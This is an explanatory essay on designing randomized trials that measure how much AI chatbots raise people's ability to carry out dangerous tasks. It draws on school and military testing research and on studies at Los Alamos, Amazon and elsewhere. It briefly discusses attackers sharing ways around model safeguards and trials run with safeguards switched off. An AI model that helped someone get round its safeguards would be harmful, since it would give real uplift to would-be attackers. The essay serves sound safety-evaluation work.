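School science offers some evidence on how far written answers can replace practical work. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reports a study in which 186 pupils aged about 11 did two experiments, one with electric circuits and one with woodlice. The researchers assessed each pupil by direct observation, the pupil's notebook, a computer simulation, and short written questions about planning and interpreting such work. Notebook marks agreed well with direct observation, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 for the two experiments, but results from the simulation and the written questions agreed with it much less. A 1999 re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, found that the simulation could replace observation about as well as the notebooks could,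 although none of the three methods was very dependable.

So a written record of work someone has done can be a fair substitute for watching them do it. Written answers about work someone might do, such as RAND's attack plans and the responses to OpenAI's written tasks, are a poorer substitute.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, therefore tested practical work directly. They ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had no laboratory biology experience. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The other five could use the internet but no AI. Everyone attempted the same common, harmless procedure, getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. It took three days, each day's work depended on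 the previous day's, and participants who failed got a second attempt. At the end, the researchers tested the samples for the product.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT and one of the five without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Tests detected the product in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

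These results are consistent with ChatGPT having helped, but they are far too weak to show that it did. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. With five people in each arm, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small counts, gives a significant result only if the arms differ by at least four people. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, for example with wording another prompt, which may have narrowed the gap.

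Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed record of how people used the AI, what mistakes they made and where they got stuck. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Neither problem would have shown up in a pass rate. The researchers also see a possible safeguard in having models refuse to give novices operating instructions for common laboratory equipment.

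They are right that a study of ten people can show how people fail but is far too small to measure how often. But their argument does not extend to uplift studies in general. It relies partly on the view that nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer from this research, whereas Amazon used its uplift study in deployment decisions. Observation alone also cannot show whether a participant who got an answer from ChatGPT would have found it on a website. That requires comparing enough people with and without ChatGPT, and researchers who dislike significance tests can report the size of the difference and its uncertainty instead. For the first attempts at Los Alamos, the odds ratio is 6, with a rough 95% interval from 0.35 to 100.

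Even their own rule of thumb for sample size leads to much larger studies. They suggest that the AI arm should be about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts on average, so a 1% chance of success per attempt is already dangerous, and the AI arm should have at least 100 people. That is still on the low side, because the chance of seeing even one success among 100 people is 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300.

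### Checking a proxy against the real task

Evidence-centred design makes the argument for a proxy explicit, but the argument may still be wrong. A university can check its admissions test by comparing scores with students' later grades. The equivalent for an uplift study would be to measure uplift on both the proxy and the dangerous task and see whether the two correlate.

Vaccaro and colleagues outline how researchers could judge whether a proxy task is similar enough to stand in for the target task. Experts rate each task on 18 features, such as the expertise it takes, the fields of knowledge it draws on and how easily others could detect it. A formula converts the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on both tasks in many proxy-target pairs and calculate how well the results correlate. From these data, they fit a curve that gives the chance that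 a proxy with a given similarity score is good enough.

In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being good enough. That figure comes from a curve based on numbers they made up for illustration. Nobody should use those numbers as they stand, because the same curve gives a 68% chance to a proxy with no similarity to its target. Their suggested pass mark, a correlation of 0.25, is also low, because it means that results on the proxy account for only about 6% of the variation in results on the target. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest a much stricter standard, 25% of the variation.

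The method also requires measuring uplift on the target task. For a mass-casualty attack, that would mean helping people to attempt one. Past attacks cannot provide this measurement, since they are rare and nobody knows how the same attackers would have done with or without AI. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Amazon's study, where experts estimated how likely plans were to succeed but nobody carried them out. They call it an irreducible property of such research.

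Researchers can still partly check a proxy by testing whether uplift on one harmless procedure predicts uplift on another, harder one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this with similar tasks before extending the conclusion to less similar ones. A proxy that passes deserves more trust, but going from the hardest harmless task to the dangerous one is still an extrapolation.

Expert judgement can support that step. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the revised version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report one researcher's suggestion that, before the trial starts, teams ask specialists and decision-makers how good the proxy is and record what they would conclude from the possible results. This cannot validate the proxy, but it makes it harder for people to decide that a task was unrealistic after seeing a result they dislike.

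Realistic tasks are more feasible in cybersecurity because a practice network can closely resemble a real one, and an attacker types the same commands on both. But another interviewee called realism a major challenge there too, and asked who would care about uplift on an unrealistic task.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Even a good proxy is only one task, and people who do well on one practical task often do badly on the next. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, treats a score as a sample from all the scores a person might have received on other tasks, on other days or from other raters. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, so that testers know whether they need more tasks, days or raters.

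Shavelson and colleagues applied the theory to five sets of practical tests, three from school science and mathematics and two from the US military. In the military tests, examiners watched Marines install field telephones and Navy machinists operate engine-room equipment. Differences between raters were negligible, so one well-trained rater was probably enough. The largest source of error was the interaction between person and task, meaning that some people did better on one task and some on another. This interaction accounted for 48% to 82% of the variation in scores.

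If one task has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of a test with k such tasks:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the science study, r was 0.15, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 23 tasks. The other four tests would need between 8 and 35 tasks.

Some of this variation comes from the day rather than the task. When 26 pupils did two science experiments in May and again in October, many did better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* concludes that the usual estimates combine both kinds of variation, because pupils normally do each task only once. Making the tasks more alike would therefore not remove all of the variation.

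The choice of tasks affects group averages too, as Shavelson and colleagues found when they analysed whole schools. Estimating a school's level of achievement with a reliability of about 0.80 would require 50 pupils doing 15 tasks, and doubling the number of pupils would only reduce the number of tasks to 12.

In an uplift study, the choice matters because AI helps more with some tasks than with others. The variance of the estimated average uplift is:

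variance = τ²/k + σ²/n

The symbol τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, k is the number of tasks, and n is the number of participants. The term σ² covers chance and differences between participants. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average for tasks of this kind. Adding participants reduces σ²/n but leaves τ²/k unchanged.

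If τ is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the τ²/k term alone gives a standard error of 0.5 with one task and 0.22 with five, however many people take part. If a trial with one task and unlimited participants found an odds ratio of 2, the average odds ratio for similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75, a slight hindrance, to 5.3.

Adding tasks can reduce the standard error more than adding people. If each participant attempts one task and about half succeed, σ² is about 16. A trial with 110 participants, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, then has a standard error of 0.63 with one task. Recruiting 1,000 people for the same task lowers it to 0.52, but dividing the original 110 among five tasks lowers it to 0.44. However, each task then has only 22 people, too few to learn much about that task by itself. Each laboratory task also needs its own design, trial runs and safety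 review, so researchers have practical reasons to use only one.

The τ of 0.5 is only illustrative, and the real spread may be larger. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, the gain ranged from nothing on one long problem to about 2.9 in log-odds on a coding task, although some of that range is due to chance. The formula also assumes a random sample of tasks, but researchers choose tasks that are safe, affordable and quick. If models are unusually good or bad at those tasks, the estimate will be biased, and the formula does not account for that bias.

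Attackers, unlike pupils, can choose their own task. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, a study that finds no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Using the same numbers, suppose AI makes no difference on average across possible pathways, but the true effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.5. Among ten pathways, the largest effect will typically be about 0.77, enough to more than double the odds of success. An attacker would still have to find that pathway, but could ask the model for advice.

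An attacker needs only one pathway but must complete every step along it, so uplift on one step may achieve nothing if everyone still fails at another step. A finding of no uplift is most reassuring when it concerns a difficult step that all the known pathways share. A trial with room for only one or two tasks should look for a step like that.

### Tasks that suit the model too well

A team that has developed a vocabulary course might test pupils on the course's own word list. Pupils who took the course will score higher than pupils who learned other words, even if they are no better at reading a new text. Education researchers call such a test over-aligned with the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of the equivalent problem in AI trials, where the outcome covers only the part of performance that the model makes easier. Written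 plans and question sets carry this risk because language models are best at producing organised text.

Some of the advice from Los Alamos could also lead to over-alignment. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, since a trial cannot detect uplift if everyone succeeds without AI. Their own task was too easy by this standard. They expect that finding a task both hard enough and typical of the threat would take immense effort. They therefore suggest using a typical task and adding obstacles that people without AI might struggle to diagnose, such as tight time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

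A mislabelled sample is a fair obstacle if real attackers would face similar problems. But if researchers include it because chatbots are good at spotting such errors, they have built the uplift into the task.

A task can also suit the model too poorly. The Los Alamos team gave everyone the necessary materials, so ChatGPT could not help with choosing or obtaining them. To guard against both mistakes, people who understand the threat can list the steps that matter, and the researchers can pick from that list before anyone has tried the model on them. Picking at random, where safety allows, would also bring the trial closer to the assumption behind the task-sampling formula.

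### Who stands in for the attacker

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they study students, professionals or specialists, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost restricts the choice further. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable, but it does not make the participants resemble attackers. A difference between students and attackers distorts the conclusion if it changes how much AI helps. Greater persistence, for example, could reduce uplift, because a determined person may eventually find on the internet what a chatbot would have supplied at once. It could also increase uplift, because that person may keep questioning a chatbot long after a student would have stopped.

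Skill with AI is easier to handle. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can train participants beforehand, or measure their skill and balance it across both arms.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible. They recommend recording participants' characteristics and, if the study is large enough, recruiting a varied group to see how different people use the model. Their own participants worked at a national laboratory and may have been more comfortable with technical instructions than most people without laboratory experience.

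Studies also define "novice" differently. At Los Alamos, a novice was someone with no laboratory experience, while Hong and colleagues' 153-person trial accepted people with up to two weeks of it. Zhang and colleagues counted both English graduates and programmers with a science or engineering background as novices. Amazon's biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field.

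A stricter definition of "novice" will tend to produce a smaller uplift in percentage points, even if the model is equally helpful, because the same gain in log-odds adds few percentage points for people who start with almost no chance of succeeding.

### Novices or people with some expertise

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree or a few years in a laboratory knows what to ask, can often recognise a bad answer, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. A model could supply those, and make that person dangerous, well before it could guide a beginner through a whole procedure. A developer that waited for uplift among novices would act too late. Past attackers have also included trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science,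 and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder if they had the means. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 potential attackers in the general population but only 0.2, on average, among the PhDs.

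Both sides are partly right, and which group matters more depends on each group's chance of success without AI. In the table below, those starting chances are invented, and AI is assumed to add 2 to everyone's log-odds, about as much as Zhang and colleagues' novices gained on the virology test. The number of people with a biology degree but no doctorate is assumed to be three million.

| Group | Potential attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successful attacks |
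|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, if they start at 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 0.73% | 1.9 |
| Novices, if they start at 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.02 |
| People with a biology degree | 3 | 1% | 6.9% | 0.18 |
| Biology PhDs | 0.2 | 30% | 76% | 0.09 |

If novices have a one in 1,000 chance of success without AI, they account for most of the added danger. If their chance is one in 100,000, they add less than either trained group, and people with an ordinary degree add the most. Nobody knows the true chances without AI, and they differ between procedures. The table also leaves out the possibility that a skilled attacker would cause more deaths per attack.

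The critics' claim that skilled people benefit first is plausible but unproven. It does not always hold, since novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest challenge in RAND's cyber trial. But when a procedure is still far beyond novices, a trial with partly trained people is more likely to give an early warning. Results from novices matter more as the procedure comes within their reach.

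Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving skilled people out of Amazon's study. The first is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who were not previously a threat. This is a good reason for a company applying such a framework, but it does not address the objection that the frameworks focus on the wrong question. The second is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. Random assignment should prevent this, because existing ability raises the scores of both arms.

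They also exclude people with no scientific training from most of the study, reasoning that such people could not act on a model's guidance. Whether that is true depends partly on how good the guidance is, so it could stop being true with a better model.

Experts are harder to study than novices because there are fewer of them, their time costs more and their abilities vary widely. One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, so that differences in ability between experts affect the comparison less. Half would start with AI and half without, and the researchers would also vary which task is done with AI, in case one is easier. Experts who start with AI could still use what they learn from it in the task without it.

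## Deciding what help participants may have

Once researchers have a task and participants, they must decide what each arm may use. Mathematics examiners faced a similar decision when cheap calculators reached schools, and ran experiments to see how calculators would affect their questions.

### What calculators did to mathematics tests

*Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell, 1995) reports an experiment in which college-bound students from 275 American high schools answered 70 mathematics questions from the SAT. A randomly chosen half could use calculators. The calculators raised scores on some questions, lowered them on others and made no difference on the rest. A question's difficulty did not predict whether calculators would affect scores, since they affected some easy questions and some hard ones. Calculators also made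 some questions better measures of mathematical reasoning and others worse.

Two examples suggest why. In British national tests, one in ten 14-year-olds could not multiply 840 by 63, according to The Independent's *Examiners limit calculator use in school maths tests*. With a calculator, that question measures little more than whether a pupil can press the right keys. Suppose instead that pupils must work out how many 16-seat minibuses 150 people need. The calculator shows 9.375, and the pupil still has to see that the answer is 10. A calculator may even improve this question, because pupils who reason well no longer get it wrong through a slip in long division.

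*Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) concluded that some SAT questions were unsuitable for a test that allows calculators, because they measure quite different skills when a calculator is used. It also examined anchor tests, the sets of shared questions that examiners use to put two versions of an exam on the same scale. An anchor test works only if both groups take it under the same calculator rule. Similarly, if researchers reuse a task to compare this year's uplift with last year's but allow more help in the second trial, the task no longer puts the two results on the same scale.

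A tool can also matter less than people expect. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) tested nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. One section had 40 questions that students could solve without a calculator, but about half the students were allowed to use one. Calculators substantially improved performance on only three of the 40 questions. However, scores on that section were less reliable among the students who could use calculators.

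As a compromise, the British examiners barred calculators from one of the two mathematics papers that 600,000 11-year-olds took, so that that paper measured arithmetic and the other could measure what pupils did with a calculator.

### Which skills AI replaces and which it leaves

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI tools can change the nature of a task. Researchers can prepare for this by listing the parts of their task and writing down, before the trial, which skill the AI could replace and which it would leave to the participant. For a laboratory task with a chatbot, the list might look like this:

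| Part of the task | What the chatbot can take over | What it leaves to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Searching for sources and summarising them | Knowing what to ask and spotting a wrong answer |
| Planning | Drafting the steps | Judging whether the plan suits the equipment and time available |
| Practical work | Giving instructions | Handling the equipment and noticing when something looks wrong |
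| Fixing failures | Suggesting causes | Describing the problem accurately and testing the suggestions |

The list shows researchers where to look for uplift. If a task consists mostly of finding information, a high score in the AI arm is weak evidence that participants could do the practical work. The middle column grows as models improve, and an AI agent may take over every part of a purely digital task.

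### Giving both arms the key paper

Researchers can also accidentally remove uplift by giving every participant the help that the AI would have supplied. This may have happened in the study by Zhang and colleagues, on the only set of tasks where novices with AI did no better than those without it.

The task was a long virology design problem that 15 participants did on a computer. They had two hours to study a published paper that described the underlying method, and then up to 11 hours to complete six parts in sequence. The control arm scored 0.582 on average and the AI arm 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think that because they handed out the paper, participants in both arms had to read one article rather than search the literature. In the terms of the table above, they had given both arms the "finding information" part. When they gave models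 the task without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature themselves, so the AI could have provided this help.

The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. With 15 people in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the results would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.18. The AI arm did significantly better on the fourth part, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth. The AI arm's scores slipped slightly over time, so the chatbots may have misled some people.

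Zhang and colleagues report that they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. Three of the ten marking criteria for the last part covered that section, so they marked people on the other seven. They also report that two of the four models they tested without human users refused most or all of the prompts, and these refusals counted as zeros, which lowered the models' average. Both problems mainly affect the comparison between people and models. They do less to explain the small gap between the two human arms, because both arms had the same incomplete instructions, although AI might have helped with the missing section.

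A better test would vary access to the paper as well as to the AI. Suppose that without the paper the control arm would have scored 0.25 and the AI arm 0.50. The uplift would then be 0.25 without the paper and about −0.05 with it. A trial that gave everyone the paper would have missed nearly all the help AI provides.

Whether to give participants such a paper depends on the attacker the trial is meant to represent. Someone with a biology degree might find it in an afternoon, and if so, both arms should have it. If a novice would probably never find it, giving it to everyone removes a barrier that the AI might have helped them overcome. Researchers could check before the trial by asking a few people similar to the participants to look for the paper without AI.

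### Help that benefits some people more than others

An accommodation is a change to a test's format or conditions that removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill the test measures. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) gives the examples of a reader for a student with a severe visual impairment taking a history exam, which does not measure eyesight, and a laptop for a law graduate whose brain injury affects motor control, since the bar exam does not measure handwriting.

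The same help can be fair on one test and unfair on another. Having someone read the test aloud, for example, would turn a reading test into a listening test. American state policies reflected this at the turn of the century, according to Thurlow and Bolt (2001), in *Empirical Support for Accommodations Most Often Allowed in State Policy*. Of the 48 states with statewide tests, 37 allowed extra time, 32 of them without restrictions. Reading the test aloud was allowed in 34 states, but only four allowed it without restrictions.

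According to the interaction hypothesis, a fair accommodation should raise the scores of people who need it but not the scores of people who don't. Suppose extra time raises the average score of pupils with a reading disability from 40 to 55, and that of other pupils from 70 to 72. The first group gains 15 points and the second gains 2, so the interaction is the difference, 13 points. It suggests that the timed test had been measuring reading speed in the first group.

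Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, reviewed about 40 studies and found that the hypothesis rarely held in this strict form. Usually both groups gained, and the group that needed help gained more. They proposed a revised version that requires only that the group needing help gain more. In one meta-analysis they cite, the difference was small for extra time, with gains of 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for others. They infer that many tests give everyone too little time.

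An uplift study can use the same two-by-two layout, with novices and experts in place of the two groups of pupils and AI in place of extra time. The figures below are invented:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Experts | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

Here the interaction is 15 points in the novices' favour. In a school, that would be good news, because the help would have removed an obstacle unrelated to the subject. In a misuse study, the obstacle is lack of expertise, which keeps most people from causing harm, so a larger gain for novices means that AI is replacing some of the expertise they lack. Novices with AI still score 25 points below experts without it, and the list of skills that AI leaves to the participant may help explain why.

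If novices and experts gained about equally, AI might be supplying something both groups lack, such as time. If experts gained more, using the AI well probably takes knowledge that novices do not have, and a trial with novices alone would miss the greater danger.

A ceiling effect can produce a false interaction. Sireci and his co-authors describe a 1991 experiment in which 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without took a reading test. The researcher recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with disabilities gained significantly from the extra time, but anyone who had finished within 20 minutes could not gain. In an uplift study, if nearly all the experts can do a task without AI, they have little room to show uplift, so a small gain is weak evidence of how useful the AI is to them.

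With equal numbers in all four cells, the layout also requires about four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average uplift. Asking specialists to judge who would benefit from AI may be a poor substitute. In two school experiments that Sireci and his co-authors review, teachers recommended many more accommodations than their pupils turned out to need.

In one of those experiments, reading aloud benefited only the pupils with learning disabilities, whereas extra time and large print benefited pupils with and without disabilities about equally. But reading aloud was the only accommodation that pupils received individually, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention. An AI arm can have the same problem if its members get a training session and a friendly instructor while the control arm gets neither. The BCG trial avoided this by training both arms.

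### Help in graded steps

Dynamic assessment records how much help a person needs to solve a problem, whereas ordinary tests record whether they succeeded under fixed rules. The examiner starts with no help, then offers a vague hint, then a more specific one, and notes when the pupil solves the problem. The idea owes much to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who gave the example of two children who get the same score, that of an eight-year-old, when tested without help. With help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds.

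The method suits uplift studies because "access to AI" can mean different amounts of help, from a chatbot alone to a chatbot with an experienced user assisting in person. A graded design would have made the expert's ad hoc help in the Los Alamos pilot a planned and recorded stage.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to two arms of 100. Each person works on a harmless task for up to four stages of equal length, stopping when they finish. The table uses invented numbers to show how many people have finished by the end of each stage.

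| Stage | Help in the AI arm | Help in the control arm | Finished, AI arm | Finished, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet | Internet | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Chatbot added | More time | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | Coaching in using the chatbot | Coaching in searching the internet | 45 | 20 |
| 4 | A short hint from an expert | The same hint | 60 | 50 |

The uplift is 11 percentage points for people left alone with the chatbot and 25 for people with coaching. The difference shows how much a small improvement in users' skill could raise the danger. The expert's hint then lets 30 more people finish in the control arm but only 15 more in the AI arm, perhaps because the chatbot had already given many of them the same information. That inference is weak because the people still stuck by stage 4 differ between the arms.

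The control arm matters as much here as in a simple trial. Without it, researchers could not tell whether people finished at stage 3 because of the coaching or because they had spent longer on the task. The stages also need fixed lengths, because if participants could ask for the next level of help whenever they liked, impatient people would look less able than they are.

Giving participants help in graded stages makes the real threat harder to estimate, because each stage builds on the last. Someone who begins with only the internet may later use a chatbot differently from someone who has one from the start. A team that needs a single estimate for a release decision should therefore use a conventional trial, and keep graded stages for finding out what limits people.

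### Choices in the AI arm

*Training.* When Alberta decided to allow calculators in its grade 9 mathematics test, Sigurdson (1991), in *Test Preparation and the Use of Calculators*, asked whether students with special preparation would have an unfair advantage. Habit seemed to matter in the SAT experiment, where students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests benefited more from having one. Even a basic calculator takes some skill to use well. When Bana and Shipley (2002) had 141 students aged roughly 13 to 15 record every key they pressed on one, only 62% used it highly efficiently.

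Training can therefore change the size of the uplift, and trials have provided different amounts of it. The BCG consultants had 20 minutes, while the 153-person laboratory trial included a four-hour session. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested selecting participants for their skill with AI, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Selection makes sense if the threat is a skilled user. Adjustment is cheaper, but it requires a good measure of skill taken before the trial begins, and self-ratings may be a poor measure. A log of what participants typed, like Bana and Shipley's record of key presses, would show what they did with the model.

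A mismatch between people and tools can bias scores in either direction. Thurlow and Bolt describe an experiment in which middle-school students answered open-ended questions on paper or on a computer. Scores on paper understated what students could do if they typed at least 20 words a minute, and scores on the computer understated what slower typists could do. Likewise, if an AI arm is full of people who have never used a chatbot, its results may understate the uplift for people who have.

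A time limit can turn a difference in speed into a difference in success. If a task takes participants 40 hours without AI and 10 with it, a 13-hour limit produces an uplift of 100 percentage points in the success rate, and a 60-hour limit produces none. Each result would be correct for its limit, so the limit has to reflect how long an attacker could keep working.

Researchers can record progress at intervals instead of relying on a single deadline. Zhang and colleagues asked participants every 30 minutes for their best answer and their confidence in it. On most sets of tasks, scores rose over time in the AI arm but barely changed in the control arm, which suggests that a few more hours of searching would not have closed the gap. However, participants could stop if they felt they were making no progress, so the flat scores may partly reflect people giving up. A determined attacker might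 not give up.

Zhang's participants could use several models and compare their answers, as an attacker could. The most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled about a third of all messages. Such a trial measures the combined uplift from the models on the market. A developer cannot use it to work out how much its own model contributed, because participants chose which model to ask and may have saved the hardest questions for the one they trusted most. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs two arms that differ only in whether participants have access to that model.

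*Updates during the trial.* Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from adding Claude Opus 4 partway through their study. But only 11% of participants used it, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same point in their work, the comparison between arms stays fair, but the result measures the effect of a changing product rather than a single model. If some participants have the old version and others have the new one, they receive different treatments. Suppose the uplift is 10 percentage points with the old version and 30 with the new one, and half the participants use each. The trial's estimate will be 20 points, which is wrong for both versions.

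The simplest remedy is for the developer to guarantee access to a fixed version of the model until the trial ends. The guarantee should also cover the safety filters and connected tools, because a change in either can alter the help participants get. Researchers who cannot get this guarantee can keep the trial short, record the version and date of every conversation, and run both arms over the same weeks.

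*Safeguards.* Safeguards should be off in a trial of what the model could teach an attacker, and on if the trial is testing the public product. A trial can measure the safeguards' effect by including a control arm and two AI arms, one with safeguards and one without. If the uplift is 30 points without safeguards and 12 with them, the safeguards removed 18 points for these users in the time allowed. Attackers share ways around safeguards, so the 12-point uplift may grow after the trial even if the model stays the same. A developer that runs only one AI arm should probably switch the safeguards off and assess their strength separately.

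Participants' comments are a poor substitute for such a comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and the researchers concluded that safeguards barely hinder misuse in realistic situations. But someone who wrote nothing about safeguards may never have triggered one, particularly when answering exam-style questions. In RAND's cyber trial, half the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

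*Contact with other people.* If someone in the AI arm tells a colleague in the control arm what the chatbot said, the control arm gets some of the benefit and the measured uplift shrinks. This is most likely when participants share a classroom, laboratory or office. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested scheduling the arms at different times or recruiting people from scattered places.

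Another option is to assign whole groups to an arm, for example ten laboratories with ten people each. People in the same laboratory tend to get similar results, however, so each additional person provides less information. The usual correction divides the number of participants by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of people in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 100 participants provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

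Banning all contact can also make a trial less realistic, because real attackers may have accomplices or ask questions on internet forums. A chatbot may add little for someone who already has a knowledgeable friend. Researchers can let participants consult people outside the trial, as long as both arms have the same permission and everyone records the help they get.

### Today's typical user and tomorrow's practised one

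Many of these choices depend on whose uplift the trial is supposed to estimate. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well users can do a task with AI now and how well they would do it if a developer released the model and users had a few years to improve. Safety decisions usually require an estimate of the second. A trial with ordinary volunteers and a short introduction measures the first, but people often cite its result as if it measured the second.

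To study the second question, it is better to assign practice at random than to recruit experienced users. Heavy users of AI may also be younger, more technical or more persistent, so their higher scores would not show how much practice could help everyone else. Researchers could randomly assign people in the AI arm to no training, four hours of training or 20 hours. If the uplift were 10, 16 and 22 points respectively, it would still be rising at 20 hours, and an estimate for practised users should be well above 22. If it were 10, 16 and 16, more training of that kind would probably add little.

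Even 20 hours of training is a poor substitute for years of daily use, and it can only teach techniques that somebody has already discovered. The model's score when tested alone is a useful check, because practised users would presumably learn when to rely on its answers.

A developer that can restrict its model later may need only an estimate of uplift for today's users, as long as it repeats the trial as users improve. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict the model afterward, so it needs an estimate for practised users before release.

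## Choosing the comparison and expressing uplift as a number

Uplift is a difference between two results, so it depends on the comparison as much as on the AI. Paskov and colleagues found that comparison groups varied widely in what they could use. Some had basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software. One interviewee pointed to trials of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete, so the apparent effect of AI in those trials is a gain over an older tool.

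Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, meaning what the comparison group inside a study may use, from a baseline, meaning an outside reference point for judging the size of the uplift. Last year's model, for example, is the control condition if researchers randomly assign half their participants to use it, and a baseline if they look up the result of last year's trial instead. With the baseline, they can't separate the effect of the change in model from the effects of any changes in the participants or tasks since that trial.

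### One result and five comparisons

Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model. The other success rates in this table are also invented.

| Compared with | Success rate | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | +18 points | What do the model and all other sources add to memory? |
| Internet without AI | 5% | +15 points | What has AI added to ordinary searching? |
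| The developer's previous model | 14% | +6 points | How much has this developer's product improved? |
| The best AI already public | 18% | +2 points | What would this release add to what people can already get? |
| Human experts without AI | 30% | −10 points | Does the model bring novices up to a specialist's level? |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, from a large uplift to none worth mentioning.

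A comparison with no tools suits a school that wants to know what pupils have learned, but it is of very little use to a safety team because the measured uplift would include whatever participants could have found by searching.

The best public AI is the natural comparison for a decision about a single release. If people can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, withholding the new model prevents little harm. This assumes that the public model will stay available and that its safeguards are no harder to get around than the new model's. A trial that removes the new model's safeguards but leaves the public model's in place would overstate what the release adds.

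Comparing a new model with the previous one is convenient for a developer, which already has both, but it is a poor safety standard because a more dangerous old model makes the new one look safer.

Expert performance is normally a baseline, since researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts. It gives readers a sense of scale, but a dangerous task may require much less skill than an expert has, or much more. Giving the control arm an expert to consult is a different comparison, which tests whether the model is as useful as an expert's help.

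### Small steps that add up

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase over a series of releases. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, and each new model adds 0.4 to their log-odds of success compared with the one before. Over five releases, their success rate rises from 5% to 7%, 10%, 15%, 21% and then 28%.

A trial with 55 people in each arm would probably miss every one of these steps. The last step is the largest, at about 7 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points. A trial of the same size that compared the fifth model with no AI would very probably detect the total rise of 23 points, which is more than three times its standard error. Each developer could therefore correctly report that it had found no significant uplift over the previous model, while novices became more than five times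 as likely to succeed.

An interviewee in Paskov's study called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because it doesn't notice the water slowly heating. It can happen even if every developer is careful. If two companies take turns releasing models and each compares its own with the other's latest, neither will ever find much uplift.

A developer may answer that it can only decide about its own release, and that withholding the model would not change the total risk. That is a fair defence of the release decision, but other decisions depend on the total, such as how much a government should spend on detecting attacks or whether the industry needs stronger safeguards. And if every developer reasons this way, the total can rise indefinitely without any single release being responsible for it.

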